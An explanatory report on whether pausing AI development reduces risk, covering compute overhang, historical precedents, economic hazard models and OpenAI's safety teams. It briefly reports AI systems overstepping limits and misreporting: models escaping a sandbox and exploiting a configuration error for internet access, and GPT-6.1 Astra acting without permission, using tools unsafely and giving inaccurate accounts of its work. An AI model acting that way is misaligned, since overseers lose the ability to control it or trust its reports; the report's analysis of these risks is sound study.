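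He gives several reasons to doubt that a paused lab would fully catch up. Labs learn by doing, so a very large training run goes better for a team that completed one a tenth of the size the year before. Better AI also brings revenue, investment and talented staff, which produce still better AI, and a paused lab misses out on some of each. A ceiling that rises gradually releases less of an overhang than one that expires on a fixed date, so the people who write a ceiling should plan what comes after it. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, don't create an overhang at all.

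*Against “argument from overhang risk”* extends this to all the inputs. A pause would lower demand for chips, chip research, data-centre construction and specialised staff. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so even generous funding after the pause couldn't speed it up much. According to the post, however, a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input while everything else went on as before.

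The post then compares how long labs would take to use up the overhang after a pause with how long the same progress would have taken without one. Suppose the slow approach to superhuman AI would have taken two years without a pause, and that alignment research is most productive during those years. Researchers lose only six of those months if labs take eighteen months to use up the overhang, but twenty-one if labs take three. The overhang does serious damage only if labs use it up much faster than they would otherwise have made the same progress, which is unlikely according to the post. The delay itself is also a benefit, since a five-year pause holds off any dangerous AI that would otherwise have arrived in that time.

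Belrose's case against a pause assumes that the limit on training would end badly. She wrote that most proposals restrict training but leave chip research alone because chips have many other uses. Lifting the limit gradually wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the hardware that labs could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also saw little reason to expect governments to follow a careful schedule. If some countries refused to join, their labs would continue while the others waited.

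Belrose also expected a pause to hurt alignment research by sending researchers back to speculation. Before GPT-3, they had no system resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and she thought their mostly theoretical work had taught them little. Christiano gave a similar reason for his possible change of mind, though Belrose was predicting the effects of a future pause.

Belrose's critics replied that hardly anyone was proposing a temporary pause followed by the removal of every limit. They wanted a stopgap while governments negotiated lasting rules, or rules that would let developers train a powerful model once they had shown it to be safe. She answered that a worldwide agreement was very unlikely, and that she would oppose one anyway because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. That may be a good reason to oppose a pause, but it no longer has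 much to do with compute overhang, because no jump would follow if enforcement lasted.

One commenter on OpenAI's 2023 plan suspected that the safety argument was a rationalisation for something the company wanted to do anyway. The commenter pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had since been raising money for AI chip manufacturing. This would increase the world's supply of compute, which seems odd for someone worried about a compute overhang. But another reader in the discussion recalled that OpenAI had reported delaying GPT-4 partly to avoid accelerating the field, which doesn't fit a policy of moving as fast as possible.

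More chips don't necessarily create an overhang, since chips that go straight into training aren't idle. But a larger chip industry makes the eventual stockpile bigger if somebody later limits training, and it removes the scarcity that was supposed to slow takeoff. The drive for chips is therefore evidence against the claim that overhang guided OpenAI's decisions, but it isn't evidence about whether labs would catch up after a pause.

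### The search for precedents

Progress in other technologies has also paused and resumed. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs from 135 entries in a database of technology costs and production and 21 case studies of technological progress. He looked for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted a case as overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. He found no cases that met these criteria.

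The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engines had meanwhile improved enormously, because the war and its aftermath produced jet aircraft. Once private buyers could get jet engines, a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record still didn't quite return to its pre-war trend before progress paused again.

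Some of the other candidates look better on a graph, but their slowdowns had technical causes and nobody imposed them. Growth in the capacity of optical cables paused because one new generation of cable needed three changes at once, where earlier generations had needed one, and capacity then returned to its trend. Particle accelerators alternated between slow and fast growth as engineers exhausted one design and found another.

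Heninger also considered bans. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient, so the cost of brewing could have fallen suddenly when the ban ended. He found no usable data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until, on Heninger's account, stricter safety rules reversed the trend. People who want looser rules hope to cut construction costs by a factor of ten or so, and nobody expects the factor of a million that extrapolating the old trend to the present would give.

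Heninger suggests that overhang may be rare because governments seldom remove a restriction completely. American scientists stopped experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines after a conference the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban. A ban may also drive away investors and, more slowly, talented people. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly during the ban.

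The search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because a technology can show overhang only if an outside event interrupts it while its inputs keep improving, and most of the graphs probably contain no such event. Heninger describes only a few real tests. In one, the land speed record, rapid growth followed the pause, and in another he lacked the data he wanted. He concludes that overhang is worth worrying about, but that people shouldn't treat it as the default.

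A reader replied on AI Impacts that AI might be an exception. Many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so progress stops when that research stops. AI may instead be limited mainly by a shortage of compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger had partly anticipated this argument. The most important difference between AI and the closest precedent, record-breaking cars, is that AI companies are among the main buyers of the chips they use, whereas the car builders bought practically none of the world's jet engines. A pause in AI would therefore slow progress in chips much more than the pause in record attempts slowed progress in jet engines.

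### What slower compute growth would do

Researchers can estimate how much AI progress depends on compute, although nobody has stopped and restarted the whole industry. Whitfill and colleagues studied the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR calls this the system's time horizon, but this report calls it "task length" to avoid confusion with the horizon of a verdict. From 2019 to 2025, task length doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially.

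In the model, task length depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. Once the growth of algorithmic efficiency is in step with the growth of experimental compute, task length grows in proportion to total compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of task length.

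They tested one prediction of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, task length rose with compute in close to a straight line, with about the same slope everywhere, and that single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared. Doubling training compute with the same algorithms raised task length by a little more than a third. The trend levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and they don't regard two families as decisive.

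They then applied the model to OpenAI's projected slowdown after 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years, because more of the required progress falls in the slow period. Adding human researchers as a separate input changes little, since halving compute growth then lowers the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50. If the levelling off among large models is real, the delays would be longer. Progress since the forecast has been faster than most people expected, so the delays are more informative than the dates.

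The second step of the overhang argument is that algorithms keep improving during a limit. In the model, they do so only if researchers have growing amounts of compute for experiments. If the limit applied only to the largest training runs, compute for experiments could keep growing, and algorithms could still contribute nearly half of the usual growth in effective compute. A limit on all research compute would gradually slow algorithmic progress as well.

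However, the model isn't reassuring about what happens after a pause. Whitfill and colleagues didn't study a temporary pause, but their equations imply that if compute returned to its old trend, algorithms would too, with the gap halving every few months. Whether labs catch up then depends mostly on whether anyone kept building chips during the pause at the old, extremely fast rate. The paper leaves out what Stein-Perlman calls learning from experience, which would slow the recovery. It also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms ever faster without needing more compute. If takeoff looks like that, limits on compute become much less effective just when they are most needed.

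### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has since paused some of its own training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely). OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

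The eleven-day pause in September was far too short to test the overhang argument. If frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows by 4 or 5 percent in that time. If task length doubles every seven months, a model that caught up completely would show a jump in task length of about 4 percent, or 7 percent if progress is now twice as fast, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between one model and the next. A single company's pause is also weak evidence about the effects of an industry-wide limit, because rivals keep training, chip makers keep their customers, and the paused company can copy what others learn in the meantime.

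When the September pause ended, OpenAI didn't go back to the old rules, which fits one of Heninger's observations, though on a tiny scale. It resumed training with internet access barred and tighter security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before resuming training. If those repairs prevent a later escape, the pause will have helped in a way unrelated to how much compute was available when it ended.

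## Models in which the date of judging decides whether a pause helped

A pause keeps the world at one level of technology for longer. If that level is already dangerous, waiting is itself risky, which arguments about compute overhang mostly ignore. Two economic models count both that risk and the risk that comes afterwards. In both models, a decision about speed can look harmful at one date and helpful at another, even if the inputs stay the same.

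The models rely on the distinction Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is danger that grows with each month spent at a given level of technology. For example, an AI system that could escape its developers' control has another chance to do so every month it runs. Step hazard is danger that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because nobody yet knows how the stronger system will behave.

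### Less time at each dangerous level

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether faster progress in technology as a whole, including AI, makes an existential catastrophe more likely. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

In their simplest model, all hazard is state hazard, and it depends only on the level of technology, A. Call the hazard at that level h(A) and the speed at which technology passes through it v(A). The world spends less time at a level if it passes through faster, so the cumulative hazard is

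H = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so passing through any range of levels faster lowers H, even if the hazard is rising and the acceleration brings the more dangerous years forward. Stopping for good is the worst choice, because the hazard then stays above zero forever and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again.

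This helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed. The paper's second model gives a reason why the hazard might fall. New technology always makes the world more dangerous directly, but it also makes people richer, and they can give up some consumption to buy safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they buy more safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the hazard rises for a while and then declines fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting. The paper calls this path an "existential risk Kuznets curve", and it resembles a curve economists have proposed for pollution.

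In their worked example, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year. It grows by 2 percent a year for about another 25 years and then slowly declines. Civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving for good. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would skip a decade of risk and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The gain from the leap would take about a century to show. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't calculate this figure, but it follows from their parameters. At any date, the world that leapt has faced the hazard of one extra decade at the far end of the path and avoided the hazard of the decade it skipped. The leap therefore looks harmful until the hazard falls back to roughly today's level. Fifteen years after the leap, for example, the world that leapt has run a risk of about 2.1 percent, against 1.7 percent for the world that didn't, because it has spent those years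 at more dangerous levels. This is a sign reversal in the strict sense, and most people who judged the leap in their own lifetimes would wrongly conclude that it increased long-run risk.

### When speed adds danger

The result assumes that everything relevant to the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the level of technology after t years is (1 + t)^k, while safety measures that depend only on time divide the hazard by (1 + t)². If k is below 1, cumulative hazard is finite and the world may survive. An acceleration that raises k above 1 makes cumulative hazard infinite, so a catastrophe becomes certain. Speeding up AI alone is probably closer to this case than to a balanced acceleration, since faster chips would not make legislatures work faster.

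The Kuznets curve also depends on good policy. The 2024 model assumes a planner who balances consumption against safety correctly, and its authors acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn the result. The philosopher David Thorstad considered an early version of the model the best argument that today's danger is temporary, according to *Summary*, a digest of one of his papers. But he objected that it tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version lets technology raise the hazard directly, and its authors think it withstands his criticism.

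For AI, the most important exception concerns step hazard. Suppose the hazard in a given month is proportional to v^ζ, where v is again the speed of progress. A faster world spends less time at each level, so its cumulative hazard over a range of levels is proportional to v^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect cumulative hazard, and hurrying only moves the same risk to earlier dates. If ζ is greater than 1, acceleration raises the risk. For example, if ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so the cumulative hazard doubles.

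Good policy can relax this condition, because a faster and more dangerous period gives people more reason to buy safety. With the parameters of the worked example, the model's threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 5 once a society is making sacrifices for safety. But this assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments, as when a city monitors its wastewater for new diseases. The assumption fails for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

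In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage from the revision reproduced in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. That rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course, but it doesn't settle whether a pause of a year or two would help.

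### Waiting against catching up

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a pause. It follows one leading lab through a takeoff that begins with an AI able to automate all software engineering. Capability, F, rises from 0 at that point to 1, where AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

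These inputs are judgements, not estimates. The first two come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range, which the lab crosses in the last three months. He notes that others put the danger much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent.

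Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing. A pause can then help only because compute keeps growing. Research capacity doubles every year in the scenario, so a lab that stops for a year resumes with twice the capacity it had and crosses the remaining levels faster than it otherwise would have. If the lab stops for δ months at capability F*, the change in cumulative hazard is

ΔH = δh(F*) − ∫ h(F) t₀′(F) × C/(e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

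where the integral runs from F* to 1. This is Gan's equation (23). The first term is the exposure while waiting: the monthly state hazard h of the model the lab already has, times the months it waits. The second is the exposure saved afterwards. In it, t₀(F) is the month in which the full-speed lab reaches capability F, and t₀′(F) is the time it spends there per unit of capability. The fraction containing C is the share of that time that the paused lab saves. C itself is e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1), where z is the month in which the pause begins and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058 a month. Step hazard cancels because the lab takes the same steps either way.

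For a 12-month pause at the very start, C is 1. The lab then crosses the first levels in half the usual time and the last ones in about three quarters. The first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, H, while catching up subtracts 0.201. H falls from 1.386 to about 1.213, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

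Starting the pause later changes the risk it removes only slightly, but the risk added by waiting grows with the danger of the model the lab is holding. The two are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the overall risk. Lowering the 75 percent would not change this cut-off, because a smaller hazard shrinks both by the same proportion. The cut-off does depend on the length of the takeoff, and a 36-month takeoff moves it to month 30.

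The catching-up that makes the early pause safer is the same rapid progress that people fear from an overhang. Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (ζ = 1) and notes that the result could fail otherwise. If step hazard rose with the square of speed, and the full-speed takeoff stayed as dangerous as before, the faster steps after an early pause would add about 0.29 to H. By this calculation, which is not in Gan's paper, the pause would raise the risk from 75 to about 78 percent. Nobody has measured how AI risk varies with speed, so it is uncertain even whether an early pause would raise or lower the risk.

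A steady slowdown is worse than an early pause when safety research achieves nothing. Under one of Gan's rules, capability research gets 7.7 percent of the lab's compute throughout instead of 50 percent. The takeoff then lasts 30 months, the lab spends longer at every level, and the risk rises by 5.4 points.

### A late pause judged at two dates

Gan reports that a pause beginning at month 15, after the cut-off, raises the final risk by 7.7 points. He doesn't report how the risk builds up over time, but it can be calculated from the same formulas, and at first the pause looks like a great success.

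By month 15, the lab has reached a capability of 0.493 and the cumulative hazard H is 0.338, so the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is 28.7 percent. The lab then stops, with a model whose state hazard is 0.05135 a month. Three months of waiting add 0.154, which brings H to 0.492 at month 18 and the chance of a catastrophe so far to 38.9 percent. By then, the full-speed lab has completed its takeoff and run the whole 75 percent risk.

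The other nine months of the pause bring H to 0.954. At full speed, the remaining levels would have added 1.048, but catching up reduces this by 0.246, to 0.802. When the paused takeoff ends, at about month 28.6, H is 1.756 and the chance of catastrophe is 82.7 percent.

The table gives the percent chance that a catastrophe has happened by each date. A fourth column shows the pause that begins at month 0, for comparison.

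| Month | Full speed | Pause from month 15 | Pause from month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 5.6 |
| 18 | 75.0 | 38.9 | 11.1 |
| 27 | 75.0 | 61.5 | 70.3 |
| 29 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 70.3 |

The late pause looks better than full speed from month 15 until shortly after month 28, about ten days before its takeoff ends. At month 27 it also looks better than the early pause. An evaluator who published in month 18, or a year after the pause began, would correctly report a large fall in risk as of that date.

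At month 18, most of the paused lab's danger is still to come. A world that has survived until then faces about a 72 percent chance of catastrophe before the paused takeoff ends. A world that survived the full-speed takeoff faces none, because Gan counts hazard only during the takeoff. This assumption affects the comparison, and he relaxes it in other versions of the model, where danger continues afterwards.

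A late pause would look good for a while even if it did nothing to the final risk. Suppose all the danger were step hazard and proportional to speed. The pause would leave the final risk at 75 percent, but until the paused lab caught up, it would have taken fewer of the dangerous steps. Any delay looks better at first for this reason. It gives people real extra months of life, and someone who cares mainly about the next two years may reasonably choose it, but those months are not evidence that the takeoff has become safer.

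### Calendar dates and capability milestones

Comparing two labs on the same date means comparing labs with different capabilities. Comparing them at the same milestone instead shows how much risk each one took to get there.

This can reverse the verdict at a single date. At month 18, the lab that paused at month 15 still has a capability of 0.493 and has run a 38.9 percent risk. That is lower than the 75 percent the full-speed lab has run by that date, but higher than the 28.7 percent the full-speed lab had run when it passed the same capability. Both comparisons use the same events, baseline and outcome measure, and differ only in whether they match the labs by date or by capability.

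The next table shows the risk, in percent, up to the moment each lab moves beyond a given capability. Like those in the previous table, most of these figures follow from Gan's formulas but do not appear in his paper.

| Capability | Full speed | Pause from month 15 | Pause from month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.493 | 28.7 | 61.5 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 70.3 |

Judged by capability milestone, the late pause is harmful from the point where it first has an effect onward. Its effect changes sign only when judged by calendar date. The early pause looks helpful at every calendar date, but judged by milestone it is harmful until the lab has covered a little over a quarter of the capability range, because the lab has waited a year and has not yet caught up enough to offset the exposure.

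Both ways of counting give the same answer once each takeoff is complete. Before then, neither is reliable by itself, because neither includes the hazard still ahead. A milestone count is the better guide to whether progress is becoming safer, but a calendar count is the relevant one if an outside event on a fixed date, such as a treaty coming into force, will change the danger from then on.

### When the pause produces safety knowledge

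People usually propose a pause to give researchers time to work. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). A month of research using the lab's usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the lab moves its capability researchers' compute to safety during the pause, it learns about 2.16 times as fast.

Gan calculates the value of a month of pause as mA − w, where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. A short delay lowers the risk when mA is larger than w. He credits Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and Bostrom's recent work with the same trade-off between safety and exposure. Gan adds the choice of how much safety research to do during the pause, and uncertainty about how productive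 that research is.

At the start, each month of pausing with the usual safety effort saves about 0.117 of cumulative hazard (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). A 12-month pause at the start with the extra safety compute cuts the final risk from 75 to 15 percent, compared with about 70 percent when research achieved nothing. Late pauses also do better. For a lab that resumes at its original pace, another month of waiting is worthwhile until month 15.9 with the usual safety effort and month 16.7 with the extra compute. If the lab sends all its compute to customers, which halves its learning, the cut-off is month 14.8.

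The pause at month 15 therefore falls on both sides of the line, depending on what the lab does with its computers. From Gan's formulas, a year's pause with everything sent to customers ends with a risk of about 76 percent. With the usual safety effort the figure is about 67, and with the extra safety compute it is about 50. (In all three cases the full-speed risk is again 75 percent, and the lab uses its spare compute after the pause for customers instead of catching up.)

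With the extra safety compute, the verdict no longer reverses when the labs are compared by calendar date. The pausing lab's cumulative risk is about 37 percent at month 18 and 50 percent when its takeoff ends in month 30, below the full-speed lab's 75 percent both times. The verdict now reverses when the labs are compared by milestone. When the pausing lab leaves the level at which it paused, its cumulative risk is about 44 percent, against 28.7 percent for the full-speed lab at the same level. The knowledge it gained outweighs this extra risk only later, so a judge comparing the labs at that milestone would conclude that the pause had increased risk, even though it eventually cuts the final risk by a third.

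The size of this benefit comes from a judgement about pauses. Gan chose 8.3 percent so that the model would reproduce the AI Futures Project's view that government risk caps would lower the danger from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats the caps as a 12-month pause at the start. The model shows what follows from that view, such as which dates are too late, but it isn't independent evidence that a pause would work. Gan calls the productivity of safety research the central unknown. Under the steady slowdown, for example, the risk falls by 58.6 points at the fitted productivity but rises by 5.4 points at zero productivity.

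### Moving fast first and pausing late

Earlier pauses do best in these calculations because early knowledge protects everything that follows. Bostrom instead argues for moving fast first and pausing late in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers the interests of people already alive. As Gan describes Bostrom's model, development has several phases, and a pause in a later phase can be worth more because stronger AI makes safety research more productive. On this view, the lab should hurry until it can study systems like the dangerous ones and save its limited time for then. Christiano's doubts about the value of safety work before GPT-3 also suggest that later pauses are worth more.

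Gan tests the idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, and that half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end. He compares 12-month pauses with the extra safety compute, and development returns to its original pace after each one.

| Productivity of research by the end | Knowledge kept | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the lab pauses at once | Fall in risk at the best month |
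|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Bostrom's advice to wait is clearly better only in the last row, where research gets more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even there, waiting gains just 3.1 points over pausing at once. In a slower takeoff lasting 36 months, the best time to start the pause is month 26.1, which gains 6.2 points over an immediate pause.

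Those two conditions may well hold, since safety researchers do get better systems to study, and methods for today's models may not carry over to very different ones. But planning to pause late is riskier than pausing too early. In the last row, a lab that pauses nine months too early loses 3.1 points, while one that plans to pause late may miss the useful period altogether if the dangerous levels arrive sooner than expected. At full speed, the lab in Gan's scenario crosses the upper half of the capability range in three months.

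A government that also limits the monthly hazard has less freedom to wait, because a pause cannot undo an earlier breach. If the limit is 0.15 a month in the last row's scenario, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and later ones start after the lab has broken the limit. The best permitted pause reduces the total risk by 43.2 points, which is less than an immediate pause would. A judge who checks the hazard month by month may therefore prefer a different pause from one who looks at the total.

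### Rivals and the length of an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a competitor, a second country that starts six months behind the leader. At first, the second country gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, twice the original lag. A leader that pauses alone can therefore stop for about a year before it loses its lead.

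In this scenario, capping the leader's monthly hazard or forcing its researchers to use older models lowers the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the global risk. Both rules delay the leader most towards the end of the takeoff, when the follower can draw level at high capability. Here the verdict depends on whether the judge counts catastrophes caused by one country or by all countries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar split in a model of competing firms. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at a cut-off.

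An agreement to pause together would remove the fear of falling behind, but it gets harder to sustain over time. Compute keeps growing in both countries while capability stands still, so a country that cheats in secret can reach the frontier sooner in the second year than in the first. The other country then has less time to respond, so both need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. In the example, this happens at month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the beginning to 5.74 at month 24.

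An evaluator who judged the agreement after a year would find that both countries had good reason to keep it. Within another seven months the same terms would no longer hold, even though the gap between the two countries had not changed. Matched and verified safety research in both countries would extend the sustainable period to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be sustainable even at the start. Gan assumed the values that each country places on cooperation and cheating, so these dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The mechanism is still a problem for long pauses such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

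## Safety teams and the slow build-up of research capacity

The lab in Gan's model starts learning about safety in the month it assigns computers to the task. A real company first has to find people who can do the work. They need time to learn the company's systems, build tools and discover which methods help. They also need standing inside the company, because their warnings about a model are of little use if the managers who want to release it can ignore them.

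### A stock that builds up and wears out

A safety team's capacity is what economists call a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. Hiring, training, new tools and successful methods add to it. It shrinks when people leave or when a method fails on newer models, and a careless reorganisation can remove a lot of it in a week. Capacity takes time to build, but the company pays salaries, gives up compute and delays releases from the first year.

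Suppose a team adds g units of capacity a year and loses a share d of its existing capacity each year. If it starts from nothing, its capacity after t years is

K(t) = (g/d)(1 − e^(−dt))

This is the same curve as the earlier slow benefit, B(1 − e^(−t/b)), with B = g/d and b = 1/d. Capacity that wears out slowly takes longer to approach its ceiling, but the ceiling is higher. Suppose g is 10, each unit of capacity brings a benefit of 1 a year, and the team costs 20 a year from the day it starts.

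| Share of capacity lost per year | Capacity at year 2 | Ceiling | Yearly benefit passes yearly cost | Total benefit passes total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.1 | 100 | Year 2.2 | Year 4.6 |
| 30% | 15.0 | 33.3 | Year 3.1 | Year 7.4 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 20 | Never | Never |

At year 2, all three teams still cost more than they bring in. Their capacities are fairly close, though the first team will eventually have five times the capacity of the last. An evaluator could learn more about that eventual gap from staff turnover and from how many old tests still work on new models than from the teams' results so far.

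If the company closes the first team after two years, the team will have cost 40 and produced a benefit of about 19. If other teams keep half of its capacity and that half shrinks by 30 percent a year, the total benefit overtakes the cost about four years after the closure. If they keep none of it, the balance stays at −21.

### Ord on early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when such work is most valuable. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. She could have achieved more by working later,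 when she knew what work was most useful.

Early work has other advantages. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes, and a skill learned early stays useful for longer. Ord thought an early hour of movement building (persuading others to join the effort) could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before. He was least certain about this advantage, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

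Ord guessed that direct research on a specific risk in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or better direction could be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or attracts funding. A safety team that spends its first two years mostly on hiring and training is roughly following his advice, but anyone who judges it at that point will see few results.

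The advice depends on how much time is left. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. If the critical date comes before growth pays off, growth is worth nothing, and direct research done now has the full value of late research. If p is the chance of this and an hour of late direct research counts as 1, then on Ord's guesses an hour of growth now is worth 10(1 − p), and an hour of direct research now is worth 0.1(1 − p) + p. Growth is better unless p is above about 91 percent. The cut-off falls to about 66 percent if an hour of growth yields only two later hours instead of ten.

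In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world. He thinks this uncertainty matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for any one person's choice.

### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem in four years and named OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike as leaders. OpenAI also promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", to be provided over those four years. On the plain reading, this was a fixed amount that would soon be a much smaller share of the company's total. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in a year, the same amount would be 5 percent. In *OpenAI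 Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira argued that the plan was the wrong response altogether.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. In May 2024, The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had disbanded the team and that several members, including Leike, had left. According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received the promised compute.

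The decision to create the team would have looked poor that month, if judged by safety capacity inside OpenAI and compared with never creating the team. It had produced ten months of research, and then OpenAI lost people who knew the problem well. It had also used fewer resources than planned, partly because the team never received the compute. But that judgement would have been early by the company's own schedule, since the four years run until July 2027.

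Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and then its AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. OpenAI split his team among other teams, and some of its projects went to a new Mission Alignment team. Brundage planned to work on AI policy at a nonprofit, where he could publish more freely. His departure reduced OpenAI's research capacity but may not have reduced the world's, so anyone judging it has to specify whose capacity counts.

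In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left (Stan, 2026), and Saachi Jain became interim head. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team remains.

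### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, about eleven weeks after that reorganisation, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model carried on with tasks without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

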